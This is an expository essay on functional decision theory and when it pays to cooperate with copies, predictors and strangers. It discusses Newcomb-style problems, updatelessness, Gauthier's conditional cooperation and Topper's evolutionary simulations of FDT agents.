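FDT therefore meets Binmore's demand that a rational player should be able to exploit bad play. Against a habitual cooperator, Row takes the 5.

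Usually she will not know what kind of opponent she has, so the earlier threshold for choices that may or may not be tied applies. Here t is now the probability that Column's choice depends on the same computation as hers, and g is the probability that he cooperates if it doesn't. She should cooperate when t is above (1 + g)/(3 + g).

Suppose t is 0.4. If an unrelated Column would certainly defect, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting is worth 1, so Row cooperates, even though she will probably get nothing. If an unrelated Column would certainly cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 3.4, so she defects. FDT can therefore lead an agent to risk being exploited by likely defectors and to exploit likely cooperators. It recommends cooperation only as a way to get a good result from others who run the same procedure.

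### Comparison with superrationality

In symmetric games, FDT and superrationality often lead to the same choice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If the agents all follow CDT and know this, each will vote only if already convinced that the other nine will. Agents who all follow FDT recognise that their decisions are not independent, so each compares a net gain of $999,000 if all vote with nothing if none do, and votes. Hofstadter's superrational players would vote too.

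Hofstadter's argument requires every player to face the same problem, so that they can all give the same answer. FDT requires only that something in the world depend on the agent's decision procedure. Suppose Column reasons differently from Row, but studies her and cooperates only if he predicts that she will. She should cooperate if his predictions are right more than 5/7 of the time, the same threshold as for players whose choices merely tend to match.

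The players can also have entirely different options. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a driver who finds a stranded traveller dying in the desert. The driver will take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. He cannot enforce payment, but he can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether she is lying. Yudkowsky and Soares count dying as a loss of $1,000,000. If the traveller's procedure outputs "pay", she can promise honestly. In 99 cases out of 100 she is rescued and pays, and in the other she dies, for an average loss of $10,990. If her procedure outputs "don't pay", the driver detects the lie and leaves her to die in 99 cases out of 100, so her average loss is $990,000. FDT therefore recommends paying.

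She must pay after she has reached the city, when the driver no longer has any leverage over her. CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money at that point, and a traveller who can foresee that she will keep it cannot honestly promise to pay.

### Updatelessness

FDT recommends paying because it is *updateless*, meaning that the agent acts on the policy she would have chosen before learning her situation. CDT and EDT use the observations x to narrow down the situations the agent considers, so a traveller in the city considers only those in which she has been rescued. In FDT's formula, x appears only in the name of the computation, FDT(P, G, x). There, x identifies which of her possible decisions she is making, but she still counts the situations in which that decision would have stopped her from reaching the city. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, she chooses a whole policy,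 a list of what to do after each possible observation, though they say this makes a difference only in some problems with several agents.

FDT builds on two earlier proposals. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, set out an updateless theory in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work began. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory followed in 2010 and treated a choice as the output of an abstract computation. Yudkowsky also argued that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion in a way that matters. Suppose someone who follows CDT can bind herself in advance to take one box, before the predictor makes a prediction, or to give up smoking, before any cancer spreads. She will gladly bind herself to take one box, because doing so makes the million more likely, but she will refuse to bind herself to give up smoking, because that does nothing for her health. FDT recommends taking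 one box and smoking even if she has not bound herself.

FDT thus combines updatelessness with choosing for every instance of a computation. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate the two in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Their graphs pair each variable with a mechanism that fixes how it behaves. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, D̃. FDT maximises E[ U | do(D̃ = d̃) ], where U is the agent's payoff and d̃ is a possible rule. Her twin's choice changes with Row's if changing the rule means altering what their shared source code does wherever it runs, but not if it means altering only the program on Row's own machine. MacDermott and colleagues call a model "logical-causal" if changing the rule alters the shared code everywhere.

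They tested six theories on the twin dilemma and on a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In that version, the predictor puts $1 million in one box only if she predicts that the chooser, on seeing it, will leave the $1,000 in the other box.

| Theory | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Defect | Take both |
| EDT | Cooperate | Take both |
| FDT without updatelessness | Cooperate | Take both |
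| Updateless CDT | Defect | Take one |
| Updateless EDT | Cooperate | Take one |
| FDT | Cooperate | Take one |

Updatelessness changes the choice in the transparent-box problem but not in the twin case. An updateless causal decision theorist still defects against her twin, because choosing a better policy for herself does not cause her twin to have one. Cooperation with a twin comes from treating the twin's choice as dependent on one's own, whether as evidence or as a logical consequence. Arguments for or against updatelessness therefore do not automatically apply to cooperation with a twin.

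### What would follow if a fixed computation gave a different answer?

If Row's procedure outputs "cooperate" in a given situation, it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. To evaluate defecting, she has to suppose that the procedure gave an output it could not have given, a supposition philosophers call a *counterpossible*. The formula takes as given a graph G that shows what else would change if the output were different, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for drawing it, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

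They considered having Row ask what would happen if she used a different function, which is at least possible. But Newcomb's predictor models the function she actually uses. To get the right answer, Row would have to imagine the predictor responding as though the old function behaved like the new one, which is the original problem again.

They nevertheless regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians are comfortable reasoning about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. People are also fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them and at working out how the prediction would vary with their behaviour. An FDT agent only needs to answer narrow questions of this sort.

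The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is less optimistic in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which he published after refereeing the paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it. He points out that mathematicians suppose impossible things when they prove a result by contradiction, but that they then accept whatever follows, however absurd. If Row reasoned that way, she could conclude both that her twin would defect if her procedure output "defect" and that he would cooperate. She needs a way to suppose something impossible without deriving contradictions from it, and Schwarz knows of no good model for doing so.

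Her probabilities would also be incoherent. Row is certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that her procedure outputs "cooperate". If she supposes that it outputs "defect" while remaining certain of arithmetic, she accepts the premises and denies what follows from them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce in support of FDT. The theorem derives the rule of maximising expected value from simpler conditions on preference and belief. Schwarz replies that it assumes coherent probabilities and so may not apply to FDT.

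It is also unclear how much else about a procedure should change when an agent imagines it choosing differently. Suppose Row's procedure cooperates with twins and also keeps promises. When she imagines it defecting against a twin, should she imagine it still keeping promises? If not, she might reject defecting against a twin because of what the procedure would then do in situations involving promises.

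Schwarz suggests that Row drop the impossible supposition and suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who defects in this situation. Such an agent could exist, so no contradiction arises. But Row would then need some other reason to suppose that her twin is the same kind of agent, and subjunctive dependence was meant to provide that reason.

Comparing Row to a mathematician who is unsure whether a conjecture is true does not fully answer these objections. The mathematician can assign the conjecture a probability, and Row is uncertain in the same way about what her procedure will output while she is still deliberating. But she may already be sure of the output, and FDT still requires her to consider the alternative.

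### Near-copies

Even without a general theory, it seems clear that the exact copies in the twin dilemma will make the same choice. But most of the partners a cooperative agent hopes to reach are only somewhat like her. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that there is no fact about whether changing the output of one decision procedure would change the output of another when the two belong to brothers, almost exact copies, or successive versions of an AI model. On this view, FDT therefore gives no definite advice even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

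Row could use correlation, estimating how likely a near-copy is to cooperate given that her own procedure outputs "cooperate". Bentham's Bulldog objects that this turns FDT into updateless EDT, which also responds to correlations like the one in the smoking lesion. Excluding those correlations requires a measure of how similar two procedures are that isn't just how often their outputs agree, and nobody has supplied one.

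It is hard even to define when two systems compute the same function. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever a familiar one wouldn't, and omits it whenever the familiar one would show it. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both countries, but the same function in different notation if its meaning is reversed abroad. Nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is right.

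The description may matter less than MacAskill suggests. Anyone who knows how the two displays are related can work out one from the other, and the same is true of two programs if there is a proof that their outputs always correspond. A twin whose program is written in another language therefore still counts as a twin in the dilemma. This argument covers translated programs, but not a partner who weighs similar considerations slightly differently and usually reaches the same conclusion.

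Bentham's Bulldog also describes two predictors who always make the same predictions. One checks for a gene that goes with taking both boxes in 99.9 per cent of cases, and the other simulates the chooser and is right equally often. On the essay's reading, FDT recommends taking both boxes if the gene decides the prediction and one box if the simulation does, which is odd because the boxes contain the same money either way. But the example may not work. If the simulation would agree with the gene whatever the chooser's procedure output, it does not track her procedure, and FDT recommends taking both boxes in each case. If it would sometimes disagree, the two predictors are not equivalent. FDT's recommendation therefore depends on hypothetical outputs, which it has no agreed way to evaluate.

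MacDermott and colleagues describe the same gap as a problem about evidence. To apply EDT, one can observe how similar agents have fared after making each choice. To apply CDT, one can in principle run an experiment that randomly assigns choices to them. But as of 2023 there was no comparable procedure, "even in principle", for finding out what would happen if a computation had a different output. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only observed correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers regard as questionable, such as the smoking lesion.

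The gap makes FDT hard to apply to cooperation with strangers. Row can use FDT to choose once she knows how probable it is that Column's choice depends on the same computation as hers, but FDT provides no way to estimate that probability when Column is neither a copy of her nor someone who has studied her behaviour closely.

### Can a good procedure recommend an irrational act?

Even if someone solved the technical problem, another objection would remain. Causal decision theorists hold that a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it produces are irrational. FDT's supporters deny this, and its critics think extreme cases show how wrong they are.

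In MacAskill's best-known case, Bomb, the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she chooses that box, and taking the right box costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the person would take the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted "right".

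FDT recommends taking the left box. If the person's procedure outputs "left", she burns to death once in a trillion trillion cases and otherwise pays nothing. If it outputs "right", she nearly always pays $100. The left box comes out better unless she values her life at more than $10^26 ($100 times a trillion trillion). Bentham's Bulldog objects that she already knows where the bomb is, so it doesn't matter that people with her procedure seldom face one.

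The transparent version of Newcomb's problem raises the same issue with lower stakes. Someone who can see $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other would get $1,000 more by taking both. Schwarz calls FDT's advice to leave the $1,000 "insane", and he says the same of its advice to refuse a blackmailer and to cooperate with a twin. He grants that he cannot prove this from premises that both sides accept.

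Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people's intuitions about such cases are unreliable. In their view, leaving the $1,000 has the same structure as paying the driver after being rescued from the desert, yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect that the difference lies in how the stories are told. They also argue that a correct theory should justify its own use, whereas by CDT's own standards, agents who expect to meet predictors should stop following it. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept this consequence and don't consider it irrational.

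Their main argument is that agents who follow FDT end up better off. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million average $990,010, and people who would take both boxes average $11,000. Schwarz answers that this depends on which people are compared. Those who would leave the $1,000 do better on average among everyone who enters the room, but among people already looking at a full box, those who take both leave with more. The two sides disagree about which comparison measures rationality, so neither result settles the matter.

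One can also invent predictors who reward people for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, or who punish anyone for following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand, but they admit they cannot yet define fairness precisely. A game could punish anyone who acts as a copy of Row would. Its outcome would depend only on behaviour, but Row could never win it, while someone who follows another theory might. Schwarz adds that a causal decision theorist would call even Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the box.

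His own counterexample concerns a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't", the man would probably never have existed. He values even a miserable existence, so FDT recommends having children, and he ends up worse off than if he had followed CDT. This result depends on both parts of FDT. The man treats his father's choice as dependent on the same computation as his own, and he does not take his own existence as settled. A version of FDT without updatelessness would let him take his existence as settled and remain childless, and it would still recommend cooperating with a twin.

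Someone who rejects FDT's advice in Bomb can likewise give up updatelessness and still endorse cooperating with copies. But she then cannot justify paying the driver, or keeping any other bargain after the other side has done its part.

### Judging theories by their success

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, gives a more systematic defence of judging a theory by its results. He compares decision theorists to researchers testing medicines, who vary one thing, control for the rest and measure the outcome. On his account, one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem are running different experiments. If the experimenter varies only the agent's act and leaves the boxes as they are, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If she varies the agent's theory before the prediction, agents whose theory recommends taking one box do far better.

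He argues for testing decision theories by whether following them helps people get what they want. Lack of ability, false beliefs and bad luck can all prevent this, but it would be strange if rationality did too. The test excludes rigged cases. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that isn't evidence about the theory's merits, just as poisoning everyone who took a medicine wouldn't show that the medicine is ineffective. The test also gives the expected answer about the smoking lesion, since the theory people follow doesn't affect whether they have the lesion.

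Greene mentions FDT, without endorsing it, as a possible repair for the philosopher Christopher Meacham's *cohesive decision theory*, which Schwarz places in the same family as FDT. Meacham's agents act as they would have bound themselves to act before they had any evidence. Greene notes that if they reason causally, the best way to bind themselves depends on whether the prediction has already been made, and an agent with no evidence has no sensible way to estimate this. FDT avoids the question because it does not depend on when things happen.

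Greene's account supports bargains with predictors better than it supports cooperation with strangers. If an experimenter gives Row a cooperative procedure and then copies her, the procedure causes her twin to cooperate, and she does well. But if the twin already exists and the experimenter changes only Row, her new procedure has no effect on him, and she would do better with one that defects. Greene says that if a prediction was made before the agent was born, an experiment of this kind would test whatever produced the agent, not her way of making decisions. The same difficulty arises with a like-minded stranger, because Row did nothing to bring about his procedure.

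### FDT as a theory of commitment

The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes a compromise. Everyone in the debate agrees that binding oneself in advance can be beneficial, so the post recommends making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver and leaves the $1,000 in its box, as FDT recommends, without having to claim that these acts are rational when considered on their own. On this view, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about when to make one's future self depart from them.

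This makes Bomb easier to understand, if not more appealing. The person who takes the left box is keeping a commitment that nearly always saves people $100, and she has been extraordinarily unlucky. Whether anyone could keep it knowing it would kill them is a psychological question. A commitment can also turn out badly because the person who made it knew too little. The post mentions a 2023 attempt by Macé, Clifton and Kollin to free updateless agents from their past selves' ill-informed commitments, but expresses doubt that it succeeds.

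The truce covers only updatelessness. The post acknowledges that someone who makes the general commitment still needs to know what would have followed from other commitments, for example when she deals with an agent similar but not identical to her. Causal and evidential decision theorists can therefore agree about the driver in the desert but still disagree about the twin.

Schwarz would get cooperation by changing what an agent cares about instead of how she decides. If Row values Column's payoff as highly as her own, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to her, mutual defection is worth 2, and either of the mixed outcomes is worth 5. Cooperating is then better whatever Column does, and CDT recommends it without relying on similarity or prediction. Schwarz says that this is how he would design a successful agent for a world like ours. But this changes the game instead of solving the dilemma, and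 it leaves Row more open to exploitation than FDT would, because she cooperates even with a player she knows will defect. Her own payoff is then 0, and his is 5.

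## When does it pay to adopt a procedure that others might exploit?

A player who knows that her partner is an exact copy takes no risk by cooperating, because the copy will cooperate too. But most partners are strangers whose reasoning she can only guess at. Any procedure that sometimes cooperates with strangers will sometimes leave her with a payoff of 0 because she cooperated and the stranger defected, so it is worth adopting only if it brings enough cooperation in return.

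Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, comes close to recommending such a procedure outright. Topper calls functional decision theory (FDT) "worth spreading", because the more people know it, the more they can trust others to reason as they do, and the better off they all are. But FDT still recommends defecting against anyone whose choice doesn't depend on the same computation. So8res, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, warns against the common belief that agents who follow theories of this kind are friendly to one another by default. (So8res is Soares's forum name.)

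The bolder proposal, that an agent should knowingly accept some exploitation, can be reconstructed as follows.

1. Row will meet many partners and cannot reliably tell which of them reason as she does.
2. If her procedure cooperates with those who do, it will sometimes cooperate with people who defect.
3. In the standard game, each such mistake costs her 1 point compared with mutual defection, while each success gains her 2.
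4. If she adopts the procedure, enough people will cooperate with her who would otherwise have defected.
5. So she should adopt it and accept the losses.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. Other people may share Row's way of thinking, or predict what she will do and respond in kind. They may also copy her because she teaches them or because they see her doing well. Since she causes the copying, a causal decision theorist can count it in the procedure's favour.

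### Kindness, correlation and reciprocity

A single game can combine these reasons. Suppose two strangers from distant civilisations play once. Cooperating means accepting a 1 per cent risk of dying, while defecting imposes a 2 per cent risk of death on the other player. Each player is safer defecting whatever the other does, but both are safer if both cooperate than if both defect.

The payoffs here are only risks of death, so Row's concern for Column can count as a separate reason. She has three quantities to estimate:

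- K (kindness) is how much she values Column's survival compared with her own.
- C (correlation) is how much more likely Column is to cooperate if she does, because they think alike.
- R (reciprocity) is how much more likely he is to cooperate if she does, because he predicts her choice and responds in kind.

By cooperating, Row takes on 1 point of risk and spares Column 2. Her cooperation also raises the probability that Column spares her 2 points by C + R. She should therefore cooperate if 2K + 2C + 2R is greater than 1, that is, if

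K + C + R > 0.5.

Row's reasons to cooperate can be strong enough together even if none is alone. If K is 0.2, C is 0.1 and R is 0.25, the total is 0.55 and Row cooperates. The formula slightly overstates the case for cooperating because it leaves out the risk Column takes when he cooperates, which a kind Row will mind. Including that risk lowers the total to 0.515, which is still enough. The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a defector imposed ten times the risk that a cooperator accepts, a total of 0.1 would be enough.

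In the standard game, the payoffs already include kindness, so only C + R counts. The condition derived earlier for that game requires C + R to exceed (1 + b)/3, where b is the probability that Column cooperates when Row defects.

The correlation between strangers' choices may be tiny, especially if Row has already watched other people play such games. An updateless agent has reason to use a larger correlation, because she evaluates her policy as though she had not seen them play.

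Reciprocity requires Column both to predict Row well and to act on the prediction. Suppose he is right 70 per cent of the time, whichever choice she makes. Her cooperation then raises the probability that he expects her to cooperate by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7. If he has only an even chance of acting on his prediction, R is half of that, or 0.2. If Row follows causal decision theory (CDT), she would ignore even this, unless Column predicts her choice by simulating her in such detail that she might be the simulation.

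Correlation and reciprocity overlap. If people evolved to be kind because their ancestors kept meeting kind people, their kindness is partly a prediction about others. The two are still worth estimating separately, because a stranger may predict Row well without thinking like her, or think like her without knowing anything about her.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes a procedure for an agent who is unsure whether a correlation is real. She first works out what CDT recommends and its expected value. She then looks for processes that probably compute the same function as her decision, and estimates the probability of each match. If a match is real, the process's output will match her choice. If it isn't, she has "merely played into a world that ignores it". She departs from CDT only when gambling on a match has a higher expected value. In the standard game, this gives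 the same thresholds as before for choices that may or may not be linked. She can be exploited, but only in gambles she expects to be worth taking.

### A mixed population

The same reasoning applies to choosing a policy when Row meets many people once each. Suppose a share x of them will choose as she does because they reason as she does, a share y always cooperate, and the rest always defect. She can't tell them apart, so she must choose between always cooperating and always defecting.

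If she always cooperates, she gets 3 from everyone who matches her and from everyone who always cooperates, for an average of 3x + 3y. If she always defects, she gets 5 from those who always cooperate and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1 + 4y. Cooperating is better exactly when

3x > 1 + y.

| Match her choice | Always cooperate | Always defect | Average if she cooperates | Average if she defects |
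|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 70% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 2.7 | 2.6 |

Without any trusting cooperators, just over a third of the people Row meets must match her for cooperating to be her better choice. Replacing defectors with trusting cooperators raises her score but weakens her case for cooperating, because defecting gains her 2 points against a trusting cooperator and only 1 against a defector. If 40 per cent match her and the rest defect, she should cooperate, but if two-thirds of those defectors became trusting cooperators, she should defect. Once trusting cooperators make up half the population, cooperating is not the better choice even if everyone else matches her.

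A society that teaches people to cooperate with everyone poses a problem for the proposal, because it gives those who calculate their own advantage a stronger reason to defect. Meeting more cooperative people helps Row only if their cooperation depends in some way on hers.

Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, studies a large population with no unconditional cooperators. Some people engage in what the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky call *quasi-magical thinking*, acting as if their choices influenced others though they do not really believe it. Everyone else defects. Hammond shows that the quasi-magical thinkers can sustain cooperation only if they would do better when they all cooperate alongside the defectors than when everyone defects. With the payoffs of the standard game, they must make up more than a third of the population.

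Hammond calls quasi-magical thinking "rational folly" because it is mistaken by causal standards but can leave people better off. This does not mean that one person should adopt it. In a large population, one more quasi-magical thinker has almost no effect on how many others there are, so a causal decision theorist will still expect to lose by becoming one.

Sometimes a group does best if only some of its members cooperate. It is rarely best for every citizen to vote, because at some point the burden of another vote outweighs its benefit. People who care about the group's average result may then need to make up for those who do too little. Suppose the group does best when 60 per cent contribute, but only half its members follow this reasoning and the other half contribute just 40 per cent of the time. By Hammond's formula, the conscientious half should each contribute with probability 0.8.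 The others take advantage of them, but by their own standard they are right to accept this, because it gives the group the best average result.

### Choosing partners

Row could do better than either fixed policy if she could recognise the types of people she meets. She would cooperate only with those who match her, getting 3 from them, and defect against the rest, getting 5 from those who always cooperate and 1 from those who always defect. A cooperative procedure is therefore far more attractive if it allows her to cooperate selectively.

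Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) describes an agent of this kind, the *constrained maximiser*, who cooperates conditionally. As Mintoff explains the definition, she cooperates if she expects to do better that way than under mutual defection. She does not compare cooperating with defecting against her current partner, since defecting would always be better for her. A *straightforward maximiser*, by contrast, always does what is best for himself given what he expects others to do, so he defects in the standard game.

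In the standard game, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3 times the probability that Column cooperates, and mutual defection has a payoff of 1. A constrained maximiser therefore cooperates whenever she thinks this probability is above 1/3. She may do so even if Column is more likely than not to exploit her.

Gauthier's simplest argument assumes that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. A straightforward maximiser gets 1 from everyone, because nobody will cooperate with him. A constrained maximiser gets 3 from others like her and 1 from the rest, an average of 1 + 2r, so she does better whenever r is above zero.

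People are not so easy to read. Gauthier's word for them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is "translucent", because others can often predict what they will do, though not always. His argument for translucent agents uses two further probabilities:

- p is the probability that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that a defector exploits a conditional cooperator when they meet, because she mistakes him for one of her own kind and he recognises her.

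In every other case, both players defect and get 1. A conditional cooperator gains 2 more whenever she and another conditional cooperator recognise each other, and loses 1 whenever a defector exploits her. Her average is

1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q.

A defector gains 4 more whenever he exploits a conditional cooperator, so his average is

1 + 4rq.

The conditional cooperator does better when 2rp > 4rq + (1 − r)q. Dividing both sides by 2rq gives

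p/q > 2 + 0.5(1 − r)/r.

If half the population are conditional cooperators, they must successfully cooperate with each other more than 2.5 times as often as defectors successfully exploit them. If a tenth are, the ratio must be above 6.5. Even when defectors are very rare, it must be above 2, because a successful exploiter gains 4 points and a successful cooperator gains 2.

Conditional cooperators can reduce exploitation by testing their partners more strictly, but they then turn away some people who would have cooperated. This affects p twice, because each player has to pass the other's test. If each passes independently 90 per cent of the time, both pass only 81 per cent of the time.

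Compare a lenient test, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, with a strict one, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1.

| Conditional cooperators | Test | Conditional cooperator's average | Defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the population | Lenient | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Half the population | Strict | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| A tenth of the population | Lenient | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| A tenth of the population | Strict | 1.03 | 1.04 |

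When half the population are conditional cooperators, they score higher with the lenient test, because the strict one would lose them more by excluding partners than it would save them by excluding exploiters. But the lenient test also benefits defectors, and the strict one gives conditional cooperators a larger lead over them. When only a tenth are conditional cooperators, the lenient test leaves them worse off than if everyone defected, while the strict test brings them almost level with the defectors. An agent who wants a high score may therefore choose a different test from one who wants her procedure to spread.

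### Problems with conditional cooperation

Two conditional cooperators may fail to cooperate even if they can read each other perfectly. Mintoff points out that if each will cooperate only when she expects the other to, both may wait for a sign that the other will cooperate and end up defecting.

They could agree to cooperate with anyone who is a constrained maximiser, whatever they expect that person to do. But if a constrained maximiser is someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers, the definition is circular and gives them nothing to look for. The philosopher Richmond Campbell proposed a separate test, in which each player asks whether the other would cooperate after seeing her cooperate first. A straightforward maximiser would not, so the test picks out the right people without circularity. Programs that can read each other's code can avoid the circularity in other ways.

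Mintoff also objects to treating r as fixed. Gauthier's players know that whether they cooperate depends on what they expect of one another, yet each treats the others' dispositions as settled when choosing their own. If they are all choosing at once, r is one of the things they are trying to work out. A newcomer to an existing population can still use the condition on p/q to judge whether conditional cooperation would benefit them, but a population of undecided people can't use it to choose their dispositions.

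Constrained maximisation does better than straightforward maximisation, but that doesn't make it the best disposition available. The philosopher Peter Danielson favours *reciprocal cooperation*, in which a player cooperates only with someone who would cooperate if she did and defect if she didn't. This procedure is harder to exploit, and it exploits anyone who cooperates unconditionally. Against such a person, a constrained maximiser cooperates and gets 3, while a reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 5.

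Both kinds of agent have to understand how other people reason, a central theme of Morton's *Psychology for Cooperators* (2001). Morton also shows that an agent can benefit from not considering an option at all, provided others know this. If we remove the options that don't affect the result, his example is the following game, with Row's payoff listed first.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
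|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Row plays bottom | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Left is better for Column whatever Row does. Row therefore expects him to play left, so she plays top, and each gets 2. If playing left never occurs to Column, and Row knows this, she plays bottom, he plays right, and each gets 3. Column could have got 4 by playing left against bottom, but Row would not have played bottom if she had thought he might play left.

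This supports adopting a procedure that does not look for ways to take advantage of a partner. But the benefit depends on the partner knowing about the procedure. If Row wrongly thinks that Column might play left, she plays top, and he gets 0 by playing right.

### Copying and selection

So far, the shares of different types have been fixed. If people copy Row, she can change them.

Suppose everyone around an agent defects, but a share x of the people she will meet would start cooperating if she did. If mutual cooperation is worth 3 to her, mutual defection 1, and cooperating with a defector 0, then by cooperating she gets 3x on average instead of 1, so she gains only if x is more than a third. That is possible in a family or a small firm, but unlikely in a city of strangers.

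If her converts cooperate with everyone, she would do even better by preaching cooperation but defecting herself, which would earn her 1 + 4x. Copying gives her a reason to cooperate only if people copy what she does rather than what she says, or if her converts learn to recognise defectors.

Morton describes how a shared way of understanding people can become a convention. Once most people have adopted it, each person is better off adopting it too, and existing adopters benefit as more people join. A cooperative procedure could take hold this way, but the first few adopters would not yet have the benefit of widespread adoption.

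Copying can also happen without persuasion, if successful types multiply. Topper simulated this using a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, 10 for a lone defector and 1 for a lone cooperator. The population included agents who always defect (representing CDT), agents who always cooperate, and agents who follow FDT.

Before choosing, each agent received a signal about the other's type, which was right 90 per cent of the time. The two simpler types ignored it. The FDT agents used it and each type's share of the population to work out whether cooperating was worthwhile. They assumed that any other FDT agent who received the same signal would make the same choice. With equal numbers of each type, they cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected otherwise.

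These are the average payoffs in the first generation, worked out from Topper's figures.

| Type | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| Defector | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

The FDT agents did slightly worse than defectors against both of the other types, because a wrong signal sometimes led them to cooperate. They more than made up for this when they met one another. The unconditional cooperators did worst, partly because the FDT agents exploited them as readily as the defectors did.

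Topper then ran the simulation with 10,000 agents for 750 generations. In each generation, agents met at random 100 times. The program then copied 1 per cent of them, favouring high scorers, removed 1 per cent, favouring low scorers, and changed 0.1 per cent to a random type. The FDT agents came to dominate the population and also did well in six further runs with randomly chosen payoffs.

When the signal was right 60 per cent of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than the defectors. At about 65 per cent, they could cooperate and eventually took over. Topper notes that the exact threshold depends on the other settings.

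FDT also won when defectors made up 90 per cent of the population at the start, but only when agents sometimes changed type at random. Otherwise, defectors continued to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one. Topper reports that the FDT agents began cooperating with one another only when the two groups were about equal in size. By Gauthier's reasoning, they should have started much sooner. With these payoffs and signals, p is 0.81 and q is 0.05, so conditional cooperation should do better than defection once about 7 per cent of the population practise it. The delay is unexplained, but if Topper's account is right, random changes raised the FDT agents' share of the population until cooperation could help them.

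An agent who deals with a good predictor can benefit from following FDT even if nobody else does. In a second simulation, Topper had agents face Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and a predictor who was right 99 per cent of the time. FDT agents who leave the smaller prize took over within 200 generations, even when the population began with none of them. The predictor rewarded the first one to appear, whereas the first conditional cooperator in a population of defectors has nobody to cooperate with.

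The main weakness of the prisoner's dilemma simulation is that no agent can fake the FDT signal. In a population of FDT agents that cooperate on seeing that signal, a defector that could fake it would average 9.4 against their 6.7, and its type would spread. The simulation also does not test whether FDT's reasoning is needed, since an agent with a built-in rule to cooperate on seeing the signal would have done just as well in the first generation. The results therefore support conditional cooperation among agents that can recognise one another, but they do not show that agents benefit from cooperating with others they cannot recognise.

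### Cooperating with almost everyone

Unconditional cooperators do badly in all these models. They usually do badly in repeated games too, because an opponent can defect against them in every round without retaliation. In 1980, Axelrod invited game theorists to enter programs in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The winner was *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

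The early Christians look like a counterexample. They nursed pagans during plagues at the risk of their own lives, and the emperor Julian, who was hostile to them, complained that they supported the pagan poor as well as their own. Paul told the Christians of Corinth that they would do better to let themselves be cheated than to sue one another in pagan courts. The mystery cults of the time were closer to tit-for-tat, since their initiates helped one another and owed outsiders nothing. Yet Christianity became the dominant religion of the Roman Empire.

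This may have been more than luck. Kindness to outsiders may have attracted converts. Such a demanding way of life may have put off everyone but the most committed, so that members could trust one another. A group that accepts some freeloaders also doesn't have to check who deserves help, and newcomers find it more welcoming.

But generalizing from the group that won is risky. The Quakers of Pennsylvania held to their pacifism for decades but gradually compromised with the British Crown over military taxes. When war reached the colony in 1755, they gave up their places in its government so that others could fight. The Cathars of medieval France held out, and their enemies destroyed them. Christianity may also have spread mainly for reasons other than its generosity to strangers.

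If the generosity did help, it did so through repeated dealings. Neighbours saw how Christians behaved, remembered it and sometimes joined them. Row's partner in a single anonymous round can't do any of this. The example therefore supports the claim that people will copy a generous way of life, but offers no evidence that a stranger who merely thinks like Row will cooperate because she does.

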